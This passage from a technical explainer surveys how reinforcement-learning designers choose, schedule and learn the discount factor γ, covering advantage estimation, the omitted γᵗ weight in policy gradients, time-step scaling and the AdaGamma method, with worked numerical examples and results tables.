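The first three terms in the brackets are the ordinary error at γₑ, with rewards scaled up. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, as a penalty of (γₑ−γ)/(2γ) × V(s)² would. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the agent learns as if its discount factor were 0.99, with rewards 10% larger, a learning rate 9% smaller and a pull towards zero equal to a tenth of the current estimate. If a few lucky rewards inflate an estimate, it shrinks again unless more data support it.

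In random 4 × 4 grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ gave more accurate values when data were scarce, even though they measured accuracy at γ = 0.99. Standard regularisation, which penalises the squared parameters, helped about as much. They also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 worked best at 200,000 steps, and a lower γ generally did better with less experience, though results differed a great deal between robots.

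The equivalence also shows that lowering γ regularises rarely visited states the least, although their estimates are the least reliable. This happens because the agent applies the penalty each time it visits a state. Amit and colleagues confirmed in tabular tests that lowering γ helps less when the data cover the states unevenly.

Sarah Rathnam and colleagues (2024) identified a related problem for agents that plan with an estimated model. As in the survival argument, lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ acts like an added chance of 1 − γ/γₑ that the process ends at each step. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, adds a chance of 1/11. A statistician who suspected such endings might add a few imagined ones to the data, and these would matter less as real observations accumulated. Lowering γ keeps the chance at 1/11 however much data there is, which amounts to adding one imagined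 ending for an action with 10 observed transitions and 100 for an action with 1,000. The correction is therefore strongest for the actions with the most data, which need it least. Rathnam and colleagues propose setting it separately for each state and action.

Lowering γ, which amounts to imagining that the task is more likely to end at each step, has another effect when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its beliefs. The main danger in that setting is overrating actions that the data barely cover. If rewards are never negative, an ending is the worst thing that can follow an action, so a low γ makes the agent pessimistic. Hao Hu and colleagues (2022) describe this pessimism as an effect separate from regularisation. In a task where every step brings a negative reward, an early ending is better than continuing, so the same reduction in γ makes the agent optimistic.

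### Two parameters in advantage estimation

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. They need to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The usual method is generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. It uses γ and a second parameter, λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1.

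Wang and colleagues give the calculation as it appears in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm. The agent first computes an error for every step it has recorded:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then works backwards from the last step, where the advantage equals the error, using

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁.

Written out, the advantage is δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, so errors further ahead count for less.

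Suppose an episode has three steps left, with rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and the agent's value estimates for the three states are 4, 5 and 6. With γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 4. With λ = 0.5, the last advantage estimate is 4, the middle one is 0.4 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.2, and the first is 0.5 + 0.45 × 2.2 = 1.49.

Setting λ to 0 would make the first advantage 0.5, which depends entirely on the value estimates and ignores the reward of 10 that the agent later collected. Setting λ to 1 would make it 4.1, the discounted return of 8.1 minus the initial estimate of 4, because the estimates for the later states cancel out. The advantage would then include the full noise from all the later rewards. Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade errors in the value estimates against noise in the rewards.

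Since γ and λ appear as a product, they can look interchangeable. The difference shows when the value function is exactly right for the chosen γ. Errors at later steps then average zero, so λ affects only the noise. But γ still causes bias if the designer cares about the undiscounted total, because the reward of 10 counts as 8.1 whatever λ is. (In theory the policy update contains another factor of γᵗ, which most programs leave out.)

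*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 as the defaults for PPO in the software package Stable Baselines. With these settings, the weight on later errors is multiplied by about 0.94 at each step, which gives an effective horizon of about 17 steps, while the value function has a horizon of about 100. A designer can therefore reduce variance by lowering λ without changing the objective, as long as the value function estimates later rewards well enough.

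### Uneven action gaps

A low γ can also make estimation harder. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. For example, an agent in a corridor might earn 1 when it reaches the exit and nothing before. From d steps away, a step toward the exit leads to a return of γᵈ⁻¹, while a step away from it adds two steps and leads to a return of γᵈ⁺¹, so the gap is γᵈ⁻¹(1 − γ²).

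| γ | Gap next to the exit | Gap 50 steps away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0011 | 175 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 1.6 |

Walking straight to the exit is optimal at either setting, so with exact values there is no bias. If a neural network's estimate of each value is off by up to 0.005, it can misrank two actions whose values differ by less than 0.01. At γ = 0.99 every gap is larger than 0.01, so the agent always moves toward the exit. At γ = 0.9 it can move the wrong way anywhere more than 28 steps from the exit. At γ = 1 all the gaps vanish, since the agent gets the same return whenever it arrives.

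In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Harm van Seijen, Mehdi Fatemi and Arash Tavakoli (2019) argue that low discount factors fail because gap sizes differ between states, not because the gaps are too small. Training a network to minimise one overall error mainly improves its estimates in states where values are large, and small differences elsewhere are learned poorly. They propose learning the logarithm of the value instead. In the corridor, the logarithms of the two returns differ by −2 ln γ, or 0.21 at γ = 0.9, at every distance from the exit. Amit and colleagues cite the same work for its finding that an intermediate γ worked best in a family of small tasks.

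So function approximation can be a reason for or against a low γ. In Tetris, where rewards come every few moves, the accumulated errors seem to matter more, which favors a low γ. In a long corridor with one reward at the end, a low γ can make the signal too small to distinguish from errors that would do little harm at a higher γ.

### Noisy sensors and long episodes

Recent experiments suggest that the case for a low γ depends on the task as well as the amount of data. Lefebvre and Durand studied agents that cannot observe the full state by generating 10,000 random ten-state tasks and merging the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as observations became coarser. When the agent could not tell any states apart, γ = 0 was enough, since it could only repeat one action and had nothing to plan.

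They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and ten agents per setting. With clean observations, the agents trained with 0.98 earned the most reward. When sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added, agents with lower discount factors sometimes did better. With a standard deviation of 1, no agent learned the task. The result at 0.1 fits the theory, but it comes from a single simple task.

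Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite on a task with long episodes. Their agent sets the population size at each step of a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of bits by mutating and recombining candidate solutions. The agent's reward is the improvement in the number of correct bits minus the number of candidates evaluated, and the designers want as few evaluations as possible in total. Under a good policy, a search typically takes about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 for 100 bits, so searches for longer strings last beyond the 100-step horizon of the usual discount factor of 0.99.

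They compared PPO with a double deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action with a neural network. The table shows how many evaluations per bit the best policy from each setting needed on 200-bit strings. A policy derived from theory needed 6.24, and the optimal policy needed 5.61.

| γ | Q-network, original reward | Q-network, shifted reward | PPO, original reward | PPO, scaled reward |
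|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 7.12 | 7.89 | 7.55 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 5.72 | 7.81 | 7.41 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 5.81 | 7.61 | 7.17 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 5.90 | 7.62 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.90 | 7.65 | 6.86 |

With the original reward, the Q-network beats the theory-derived policy only when γ is almost or exactly 1, so bias was evidently the larger problem here. The "shifted" column shows another way to fix it. In these runs, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look attractive. The usual γ of 0.99 then gave the best result. The shift changes the values by the constant divided by 1−γ, which may be why it works less well as γ approaches 1.

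PPO gained much less. Dividing the rewards by the length of the string let it benefit from a γ of 1 at 200 bits, but not at 300, where 0.995 was best. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the variance of sampled returns, on which PPO relies more directly. On 100-bit strings, this variance stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew exponentially with episode length at γ = 1. Lowering λ, which should reduce the variance without shortening the objective's horizon, did not solve the problem.

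## What policy-gradient programs do with the discount factor

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO are meant to change the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, which is called the gradient. If the objective is the discounted return from the start of each episode, γ should appear in two places in the gradient, but most programs include it in only one.

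### The inner discount and the outer weight

The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues proved, gives the gradient as

∇J_γ(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) × ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

J_γ is the expected discounted return, and the sum runs over the steps t of an episode. The last factor is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step t more likely. Q_γ, the expected discounted return after that action, sets the size of the push. (Programs usually use the advantage instead, which reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged.)

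The discount factor inside Q_γ lowers the weight of rewards that come long after the action, while the outer weight γᵗ lowers the weight of actions taken late in the episode. Suppose an action at step 100 brings a reward at step 105. Q_γ weights that reward by γ⁵ because it comes 5 steps after the action. Multiplying by the outer weight γ¹⁰⁰ gives γ¹⁰⁵, which is the reward's weight when discounted from the start of the episode.

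With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the outer weight falls to 0.0066 by step 500 and 0.00004 by the end, so a program that kept it would learn almost nothing from the second half of each episode. By the usual formula for weighted averages, the 1,000 steps would carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones. Such an update is of little use to a designer who wants a robot to keep walking for the whole episode. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (Freund, Sarafian and Kraus, 2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons most modern methods leave out the outer weight.

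Researchers commonly omit the outer weight but rarely disclose it. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) reviewed the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, including PPO. All eight algorithms omit an explicit outer weight, and only one of the papers acknowledges the omission. The papers that introduced A3C and ACKTR wrongly present an expression without the outer weight as the gradient of the discounted return.

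### An update that is not a gradient

Thomas left open in 2014 whether the update without γᵗ could be the gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas settled the question with an example in which every episode lasts at most two steps. In the first state, one action leads to a second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns a reward of 1, the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. The agent chooses the better action with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Its slope, σ′, is always positive.

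The agent earns 1 with probability σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), one step after the start. The three possible updates are therefore:

| Update | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Gradient of the discounted return | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | γσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Update without the outer weight | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |

The first entry in the bottom row matches the discounted gradient, and the second matches the undiscounted one. The reward is one step away from the first state, so the inner discount applies there. The reward is immediate in the second state, and the program leaves out the γ that should have reduced that step's weight.

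When γ is below 1, the update in the bottom row is not the gradient of any function, even in a small region. If it were, the derivative of its first entry with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of its second entry with respect to θ₁. These derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and they differ by (1−γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive for every θ₁ and θ₂.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and both probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If an objective existed, adding up the update along the way would give the total improvement, which would be the same whichever probability rose first because the start and end points are the same. But raising the first probability and then the second gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.588, while the opposite order gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.552.

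The mismatch is harmless in this example. With γ above 0, both entries are positive everywhere, so the update keeps raising both probabilities and approaches the best policy. An update that isn't a gradient can still improve a policy, but it lacks the general guarantees of gradient ascent.

Nota and Thomas narrowed their claims in the corrected version of October 2026. The theorem covers the exact expected update, summed over episodes that the current policy generates. It shows that this update need not be a gradient, although it can be one, as in one-step episodes, where there is no later step to weight. The theorem does not establish what the eight complete algorithms do, because several reuse old data or add other terms. PPO builds a temporary objective from each batch of data, and that objective has a gradient while the batch stays fixed.

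### When the update finds the worst policy

Nota and Thomas's other counterexample is more serious. In it, an agent makes two choices that affect its rewards, and a single parameter sets the probability p of picking action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 and leads to a final reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 and leads to one of −100.

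With γ = 0, only the immediate reward of each action counts. The first state contributes 2p(1−p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1−p). The total, −2p(1−p), is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the updates push p towards 0. The expected return is 2p−1 if only the first reward counts and 198p−99 without discounting. As p approaches 0, these fall to their minimums of −1 and −99, whereas always choosing action 1 would have given 1 and 99.

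An agent that cared only about the first reward would choose action 1, so ordinary short-sightedness does not explain the problem. Restoring the outer weight also fixes it, because at γ = 0 the weight removes the second state's contribution and leaves 2p(1−p), which pushes p towards 1.

A discount factor of 0 is unrealistic, and in this example any γ above 0.01 makes the final reward large enough to reverse the update. But Nota and Thomas note that long tasks can cause similar failures at 0.99 or higher. For example, the second choice could come 70 steps after the first, and the final reward another 500 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the final reward of ±100 is then worth only about ±0.66 at the second choice. The first choice still contributes 2p(1−p), and the second contributes about −2.7p(1−p), so p falls even though action 1 has the higher return with or without discounting.

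The example depends on the two states sharing one parameter. If each state had its own parameter, the agent could learn a different action in each. Neural networks commonly share parameters across states, and an agent with poor sensors has to treat states alike when it cannot tell them apart.

### How fast the error shrinks

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, takes the undiscounted return as the goal, because few practitioners in episodic tasks want the discounted one. The analysis starts from an identity that holds for any γ:

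undiscounted return = E[ V_γ(S₀) + (1−γ) × (V_γ(S₁) + V_γ(S₂) + …) ]

For an episode with rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, the discounted values at the three steps are 8.1, 9 and 10. Then 8.1 + 0.1 × (9 + 10) = 10, which is the undiscounted return.

Changing the policy can alter the right-hand side by changing the discounted values of the states or how often the agent visits each state. The update without the outer weight includes the whole first effect but leaves out the second. In the counterexample with γ = 0, the undiscounted gradient is 198p(1−p). The update includes the −2p(1−p) from changed values but omits the 200p(1−p) from reaching the +100 instead of the −100.

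The missing part is multiplied by 1−γ, so the error is at most a constant times 1−γ. Nota uses this bound to show that raising γ during training restores convergence, provided the learning rate shrinks in the usual way and 1−γ shrinks at least as fast. The slope of the undiscounted return then goes to zero. For example, a learning rate of 1/i at update i and γ = 1 − 1/i meet both conditions, with γ reaching 0.99 at update 100 and 0.999 at update 1,000.

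The theorem has limits in practice. A zero slope may mark only a local optimum. The proof uses exact expected updates, but a program must estimate them from returns that usually become noisier as γ rises. It also assumes a smoothness condition that, as Nota acknowledges, standard neural networks rarely satisfy. For a program that keeps γ at 0.99, the result guarantees little unless the constant is small.

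*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the update with the discounted gradient instead, after scaling each so that its weights on states add up to 1. The difference again shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. For episodic tasks, the bound also grows with the square of a limit on the average episode length. It improves on the crudest possible bound only when the effective horizon is longer than that limit, which requires a γ above 0.999 for tasks that last around 1,000 steps.

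The result is more reassuring for policies with separate parameters for each state. The exact expected update without the outer weight still converges to the best discounted return, provided that episodes can start in any state and either always end or, in a continuing task, keep mixing through all the states. With separate parameters, improving the policy in one state does not force a worse action in another, so the outer weight affects how fast the policy learns but not the return it eventually reaches.

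Dropping the outer weight can speed up or slow down learning. If each state has a single best action, the long-run ratio of the error without the weight to the error with it is an average over states. Each state contributes its share of discounted time divided by its share of actual time under the best policy. Suppose the agent spends 60% of its time in one state and 40% in another. If discounting changes these shares to 80% and 20%, the average is 0.92, so dropping the weight makes the error 8% smaller. If discounting changes them to 20% and 80%, the average is 1.17, so dropping the weight makes the error 17% larger.

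Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on two small grid tasks and a swinging robot arm, with ten runs per setting. The two updates generally gave more similar learning curves as γ approached 1. At lower discount factors, the networks could learn faster with the uncorrected update, although in some settings on one of the grids they improved faster at first with the corrected one.

### Late steps as extra training data

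*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche et al., 2020) provides the most direct test of the outer weight. It compares ordinary PPO with a version that restores γᵗ, on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor, with 30 runs for each learning curve. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even though both versions were scored by the discounted return, which should favour the corrected one.

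Their explanation is that late steps help the network learn useful features, even when the rewards at those steps hardly affect the score. To test this, they built a network with two outputs on shared lower layers. One output controlled the robot and learned with weight γᵗ. The other learned from the same steps with weight 1−γᵗ and could affect the robot's behaviour only through the shared layers. This network outperformed the corrected version in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5.

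They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at γ = 0.95. The agent therefore learned from late steps the opposite of what it needed early on, and ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in 10 of 12 tasks. Dropping the outer weight seems to help when late steps resemble early ones, as they do for a robot that repeats the same stride. But the evidence comes from only two kinds of robot, and on one of them the two-output network did not clearly help at the three lowest discount factors.

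Zhang and colleagues also asked what happens when the goal is the undiscounted return. In that case the correct outer weight is 1 at every step, so dropping γᵗ is no mistake and the inner discount causes the bias. On six simulated robots, PPO nevertheless always did best with an inner discount below 1, and setting it to 1 usually hurt. (They left out generalised advantage estimation, whose λ would have blurred the effect of γ.)

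Lower variance explains part of this, but probably not all. Giving the value network extra sampled transitions, which should reduce noise, roughly preserved performance at γ = 0.99 but sharply reduced it in 4 of 6 tasks at γ = 1. The network seemed to make worse predictions for states it had not trained on. Another test replaced discounting with a plain sum of the next H rewards, so that changing the horizon would not also scale down the noise. An intermediate H usually worked best, but its advantage disappeared when the network had to predict values for all horizons up to 1,024 steps, whichever one the agent used. This suggests that long-horizon values need features that are harder to learn, which is a drawback of a high γ in addition to the noisier returns.

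### What γ means without the outer weight

In an agent trained this way, γ sets how far into the future rewards count when the program credits an action, measured from the step at which the action is taken. It does not make step 500 matter less than step 1, because both steps count equally in the update. Since the update need not be the gradient of any function, a designer cannot in general describe the finished policy as maximising the discounted return, or even as an attempt to do so.

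The omission matters most when γ comes from the task. If γ is a survival probability, a program without the outer weight accounts for the chance of termination when it estimates the value of actions, but weights late steps as if the process were certain to reach them. A designer can correct this by making the simulator end the episode with probability 1−γ after each step and setting γ to 1 in the program, which makes late steps appropriately rare in the data. If γ comes from an interest rate, a decision in year 30 should count for less than one today, but a program without the outer weight gives both the same influence on the policy.

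## How designers set, schedule and learn the discount factor

Wang and colleagues give 0.99 and 0.995 as the usual values of γ in standard algorithms. The program applies γ once per decision, so how patient these values make an agent depends on how much time passes between decisions.

### Discounting per step and per second

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99. A reward one second away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the designer doubles the rate to twenty decisions a second and keeps γ at 0.99, the weight falls to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Replacing γ with its square root, about 0.995, restores the original weight.

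As a general rule, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, recommend discounting by γ^δ at each step and multiplying the rewards by δ, where γ is the discount per second and δ is the length of a step in seconds. Scaling the rewards makes sense when they build up over time, such as a point for every step a robot stays upright, because a faster controller would otherwise collect more of them per second. A single reward for reaching a goal does not need to be scaled.

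Short time steps still cause a problem after γ is rescaled. An action held for a hundredth of a second changes the future about a tenth as much as the same action held for a tenth of a second. The action gaps, which are the differences in value between actions, therefore shrink while the values themselves stay about the same size, so a network's errors are more likely to put the actions in the wrong order.

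Tallec and colleagues found that shorter time steps hurt DDPG, an algorithm that learns action values for continuous movements, even when γ was rescaled. It performed worse on two simulated robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and less consistently on a pendulum. Their alternative separately learns the value of a state and the advantage of each action per unit of time. It performed well across different step lengths on the pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker, but the result was less clear on Half-Cheetah.

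Converting steps into seconds also makes published values easier to interpret. OpenAI reported in 2018 that it raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the agents acted on every fourth frame, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. At γ = 0.998, a reward loses half its weight after 346 steps, or 46 seconds. At 0.9997, this takes 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes. Matches last about 45 minutes, so even at 0.9997, a reward at the end of a match has only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start.

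### How much the choice matters

In *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They found γ to be one of the most important settings and recommended starting at 0.99 and tuning it for each task.

More recently, Wang and colleagues found that the effect of γ varies between tasks. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns action values and adds a bonus for varied behaviour. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, SAC's average score was 724 at γ = 0.9, 6,346 at 0.98 and 5,576 at 0.999. On Ant, it scored 1,223, 3,761 and 918 at the same settings. On a navigation task with penalties for unsafe behaviour, every γ they tried between 0.9 and 0.999 gave a score between 25.9 and 28.0.

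An unusually low γ can work best when the reward is flawed. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) trained about 7,400 models to trace nerve pathways in brain scans. Each agent moves through the image in steps of 0.75 mm, following the local direction of the fibres. For each of nine algorithms, the researchers searched a grid of settings and chose the one with the highest share of paths joining regions that really are connected. Most of the chosen discount factors were between 0.5 and 0.85. At these values, a reward loses half its weight within 0.75 to 3.2 mm, although the paths are 20 to 200 mm long.

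Their explanation is that a low γ discourages the agent from exploiting the reward. The agent earns a reward at every step for following the fibres smoothly, so longer paths earn more even if they are anatomically wrong. It can therefore turn around before it reaches grey matter, where the path should end, and keep collecting rewards. Suppose it can either finish properly and earn 1 on each of five more steps, or turn around, earn 0.2 on each of five steps, and then earn 1 on each of another fifty. Turning around then gives a higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.85.

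Théberge and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The lowest value in their search was 0.5, so a lower γ might have done better. Their group's earlier work had favoured higher discount factors, with steps about three times as long on one of the datasets. Shorter steps need a higher γ to keep the same horizon in millimetres, so the change in step length cannot explain the disagreement. A low γ only lessens the effects of the poor reward. Théberge and colleagues recommend rewarding agents for connecting plausible regions instead.

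The best γ can also depend on how the designer scores the candidate settings. Nguyen and colleagues trained agents to control a genetic algorithm and let an automatic tuner choose seven PPO settings together, with γ anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The tuner scored both stability during training and the quality of the best policy, averaged over three string lengths. After about a week it chose γ = 0.986 and λ = 0.705. Training became more stable, but the policies for all three lengths were worse than with the default settings. On 100-bit strings, the best policy needed 6.62 evaluations per bit, compared with 6.40 at the default settings and 5.97 when they changed only γ, setting it to 1.

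### Schedules and rules of thumb

Designers can also raise γ as training progresses, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the best γ for training increases with the amount of data.

Vincent François-Lavet, Raphael Fonteneau and Damien Ernst proposed a simple schedule in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). After each block of training, it reduces the distance between γ and 1 by 2%:

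new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ)

Starting from 0.95, γ reaches 0.99 after about 80 blocks, and the effective horizon grows from 20 steps to 100. Increasing γ this way reportedly reduced the number of steps a deep Q-network needed to learn Atari games.

Other rules set γ from the length of an episode. Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced TD-MPC2 in 2023 as an algorithm that could be used on many control tasks without separate tuning. It sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the expected episode length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. An episode of 500 steps gets a γ of 0.99, and one of 100 steps gets 0.95.

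A rule like this ignores the reward, which can matter just as much. In the genetic algorithm task, searches on 100-bit strings take about 150 steps under a good policy, so the TD-MPC2 rule would set γ to 0.967. But with the original reward, Nguyen and colleagues' Q-network needed fewer evaluations per bit at γ = 1 (5.50) than at γ = 0.99 (6.44).

On 500-bit strings, where they count at least 400 steps per search, the rule would give a discount factor of about 0.988. This is close to the 0.99 that worked well when they subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration. With that reward and γ = 0.99, the Q-network needed 6.22 evaluations per bit on 500-bit strings, 6.49 on 1,000-bit strings and 6.66 on 2,000-bit strings. With the original reward and γ = 1, it needed 6.24, 6.72 and 7.19. The horizon of about 100 steps that γ = 0.99 gives was therefore enough even for very long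 searches, provided the reward encouraged exploration.

### Adjusting γ during training

Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver let the program adjust γ itself in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each round has three stages:

1. The program updates the agent's parameters as usual, with the current γ.
2. It scores the updated agent on new experience, using a second discount factor, γ′, that the designer has fixed.
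3. It calculates how a slightly different γ in the first stage would have changed this score, and moves γ in the direction that improves it.

They applied the same procedure to λ and reported the best results at the time on 57 Atari games. Because γ′ stays fixed, the program cannot improve its score just by making the scoring easier, but the designer still has to choose γ′.

### A separate discount for every state

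AdaGamma (Wang et al., 2026) uses a small neural network to choose a γ for each state, usually between 0.9 and 0.999. SAC or PPO then uses this γ whenever it discounts the value of the next state.

Training this network to minimise the squared prediction error, (r + γV(s′) − V(s))², does not reliably lead it to a useful γ, because the value function adjusts to whatever γ the network sets. If every step gives a reward of 1, the error is zero with γ = 0.9 and a value of 10, and also with γ = 0.99 and a value of 100. If the value estimates are noisy, the network can reduce the error without learning anything about the task, since lowering γ shrinks the contribution of noise in V(s′).

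Wang and colleagues observed this collapse in five runs on the navigation task. γ averaged 0.911 and varied across 2,048 test states with a standard deviation of only 0.0014. Without extra penalties on extreme values, γ fell to the minimum of 0.9 in every state. Measuring the error on data held back from the value function's update did not help. γ then averaged 0.9 on all three main tasks, and SAC scored only 616 on Humanoid.

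AdaGamma instead minimises what its designers call a return-consistency loss:

(r + γ(s)V(s′) − G)²

G is the discounted sum of the next five rewards plus the discounted value of the state that follows them. The program calculates G with a separate reference discount, γ̄, and holds G and the value estimates fixed while it adjusts γ(s). Suppose there is no immediate reward, V(s′) is 50 and G is 48. The best γ(s) is then 0.96, and lowering γ(s) to 0.9 would increase the error. On the navigation task, with γ̄ held constant, this loss gave an average γ of 0.971. The standard deviation across states was 0.022, about 15 times as large as before.

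The differences in γ(s) between states are harder to interpret. If the value function were exactly right for γ̄ and all the data came from the current policy, G would equal r + γ̄V(s′) on average, and the best γ(s) would be γ̄ everywhere. So the differences arise where the value estimates disagree with the five-step returns. For example, if V(s′) is too high compared with what the agent goes on to collect, γ(s) falls to compensate. The lower γ(s) may well help the agent learn, but it does not show that the distant future matters less in that state.

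### Results on simulated robots

The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs. For the middle column, I chose the best score from any fixed γ that Wang and colleagues tried and put that γ in parentheses.

| Task | Fixed γ of 0.99 | Best fixed γ | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,371 ± 11 | 6,346 ± 15 (0.98) | 6,908 ± 22 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,101 ± 748 | 3,779 ± 645 (0.975) | 4,130 ± 1,155 |
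| Navigation, SAC | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 1.1 (0.98) | 28.3 ± 1.1 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 412 ± 40 | 456 ± 28 (0.995) | 477 ± 51 |
| Ant, PPO | 990 ± 114 | 1,065 ± 194 (0.998) | 1,172 ± 190 |
| Navigation, PPO | 22.6 ± 1.3 | 25.7 ± 1.3 (0.999) | 26.3 ± 0.9 |

AdaGamma has the highest average in every row, but a better fixed γ would have given SAC about two thirds of the same improvement on Humanoid and Ant. AdaGamma's lead over the best fixed γ is large compared with the spread between runs only for SAC on Humanoid. For SAC on Ant, the lead of 351 points is smaller than either standard deviation.

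On the navigation task, AdaGamma also reduced SAC's average safety cost from 52.5 ± 40.8 to 29.4 ± 18.6, still above the task's limit of 25. The improvement depended on the length of the returns in the loss. With ten-step instead of five-step returns, the cost was 56.2 ± 36.9.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to γ varying between states, because fixing γ at the learned average gave lower scores. This explanation is doubtful in some cases. The average learned γ was 0.9989 for SAC on the navigation task and 0.9990 for PPO on Ant, while the maximum allowed was 0.999. With averages this close to the maximum, γ could hardly vary between states. Part of the benefit may instead come from γ rising from its initial value of 0.98 during training, as it would under a schedule, or the differences in score may be due to chance.

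### A trial with a million users

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma on JD Logistics' platform. JD Logistics is a Chinese delivery company. In a four-week trial, they randomly assigned about a million users to either standard SAC or SAC with AdaGamma. Both systems chose which coupons to offer. The reward favoured growth in orders and penalised unusually generous coupons.

AdaGamma produced a larger increase in orders per user throughout the trial. The researchers describe the gains as statistically reliable but show their size only in a chart. Coupon spending as a share of sales differed by less than 0.1% between the groups, so more generous offers do not explain the result. The trial is good evidence that the new system worked better than the standard one, but it does not show that a separate γ for each state was the reason, because neither group used a SAC agent with a carefully tuned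 fixed γ.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems about AdaGamma assume a finite table of states, exact averages and a fixed γ(s). Under these conditions, the Bellman update remains a contraction as long as every γ(s) is below some limit less than 1. Repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy then leads to the best policy for that γ(s).

Another theorem limits how much the values can change when γ(s) changes, but it allows very large changes when γ is close to 1. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for varied behaviour, if two discount functions are capped at 0.999 and differ by 0.001, the theorem allows the resulting values to differ by up to 1,000 times the largest reward, which is as large as any value can be.

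Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not cover neural networks, PPO, or the way γ(s) and the value function change together during training. The theorems also don't show that the best policy for a learned γ(s) earns a high undiscounted total reward, the measure the researchers use to judge the finished agents.

### When the score uses a different γ

The reference discount γ̄ does not connect AdaGamma to that final score either. In the main SAC experiments, γ̄ moves a tenth of the way towards the average learned γ every five episodes, so both can drift together. On the navigation task, the average learned γ was 0.971 in short runs with a fixed reference, but 0.9989 in the longer main experiment, where the reference could move.

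Fixing the scoring discount γ′, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids this drift, but the learned γ can still differ greatly from γ′. In the hazard fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. If the designer scores the agent by its undiscounted total reward, γ′ is 1 and the left branch is better.

During training, the right branch appears to be worth 50γ(1 − γ), which is highest at γ = 0.5. The meta-gradient improves the score by making this branch look worse, so it moves γ further from 0.5. γ rises towards 1 if it starts at 0.6 and falls towards 0 if it starts at 0.4. Both agents learn to choose the left branch and get the same score, even though one gives future rewards almost full weight and the other gives them almost none.

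## Discounting in the training of language models

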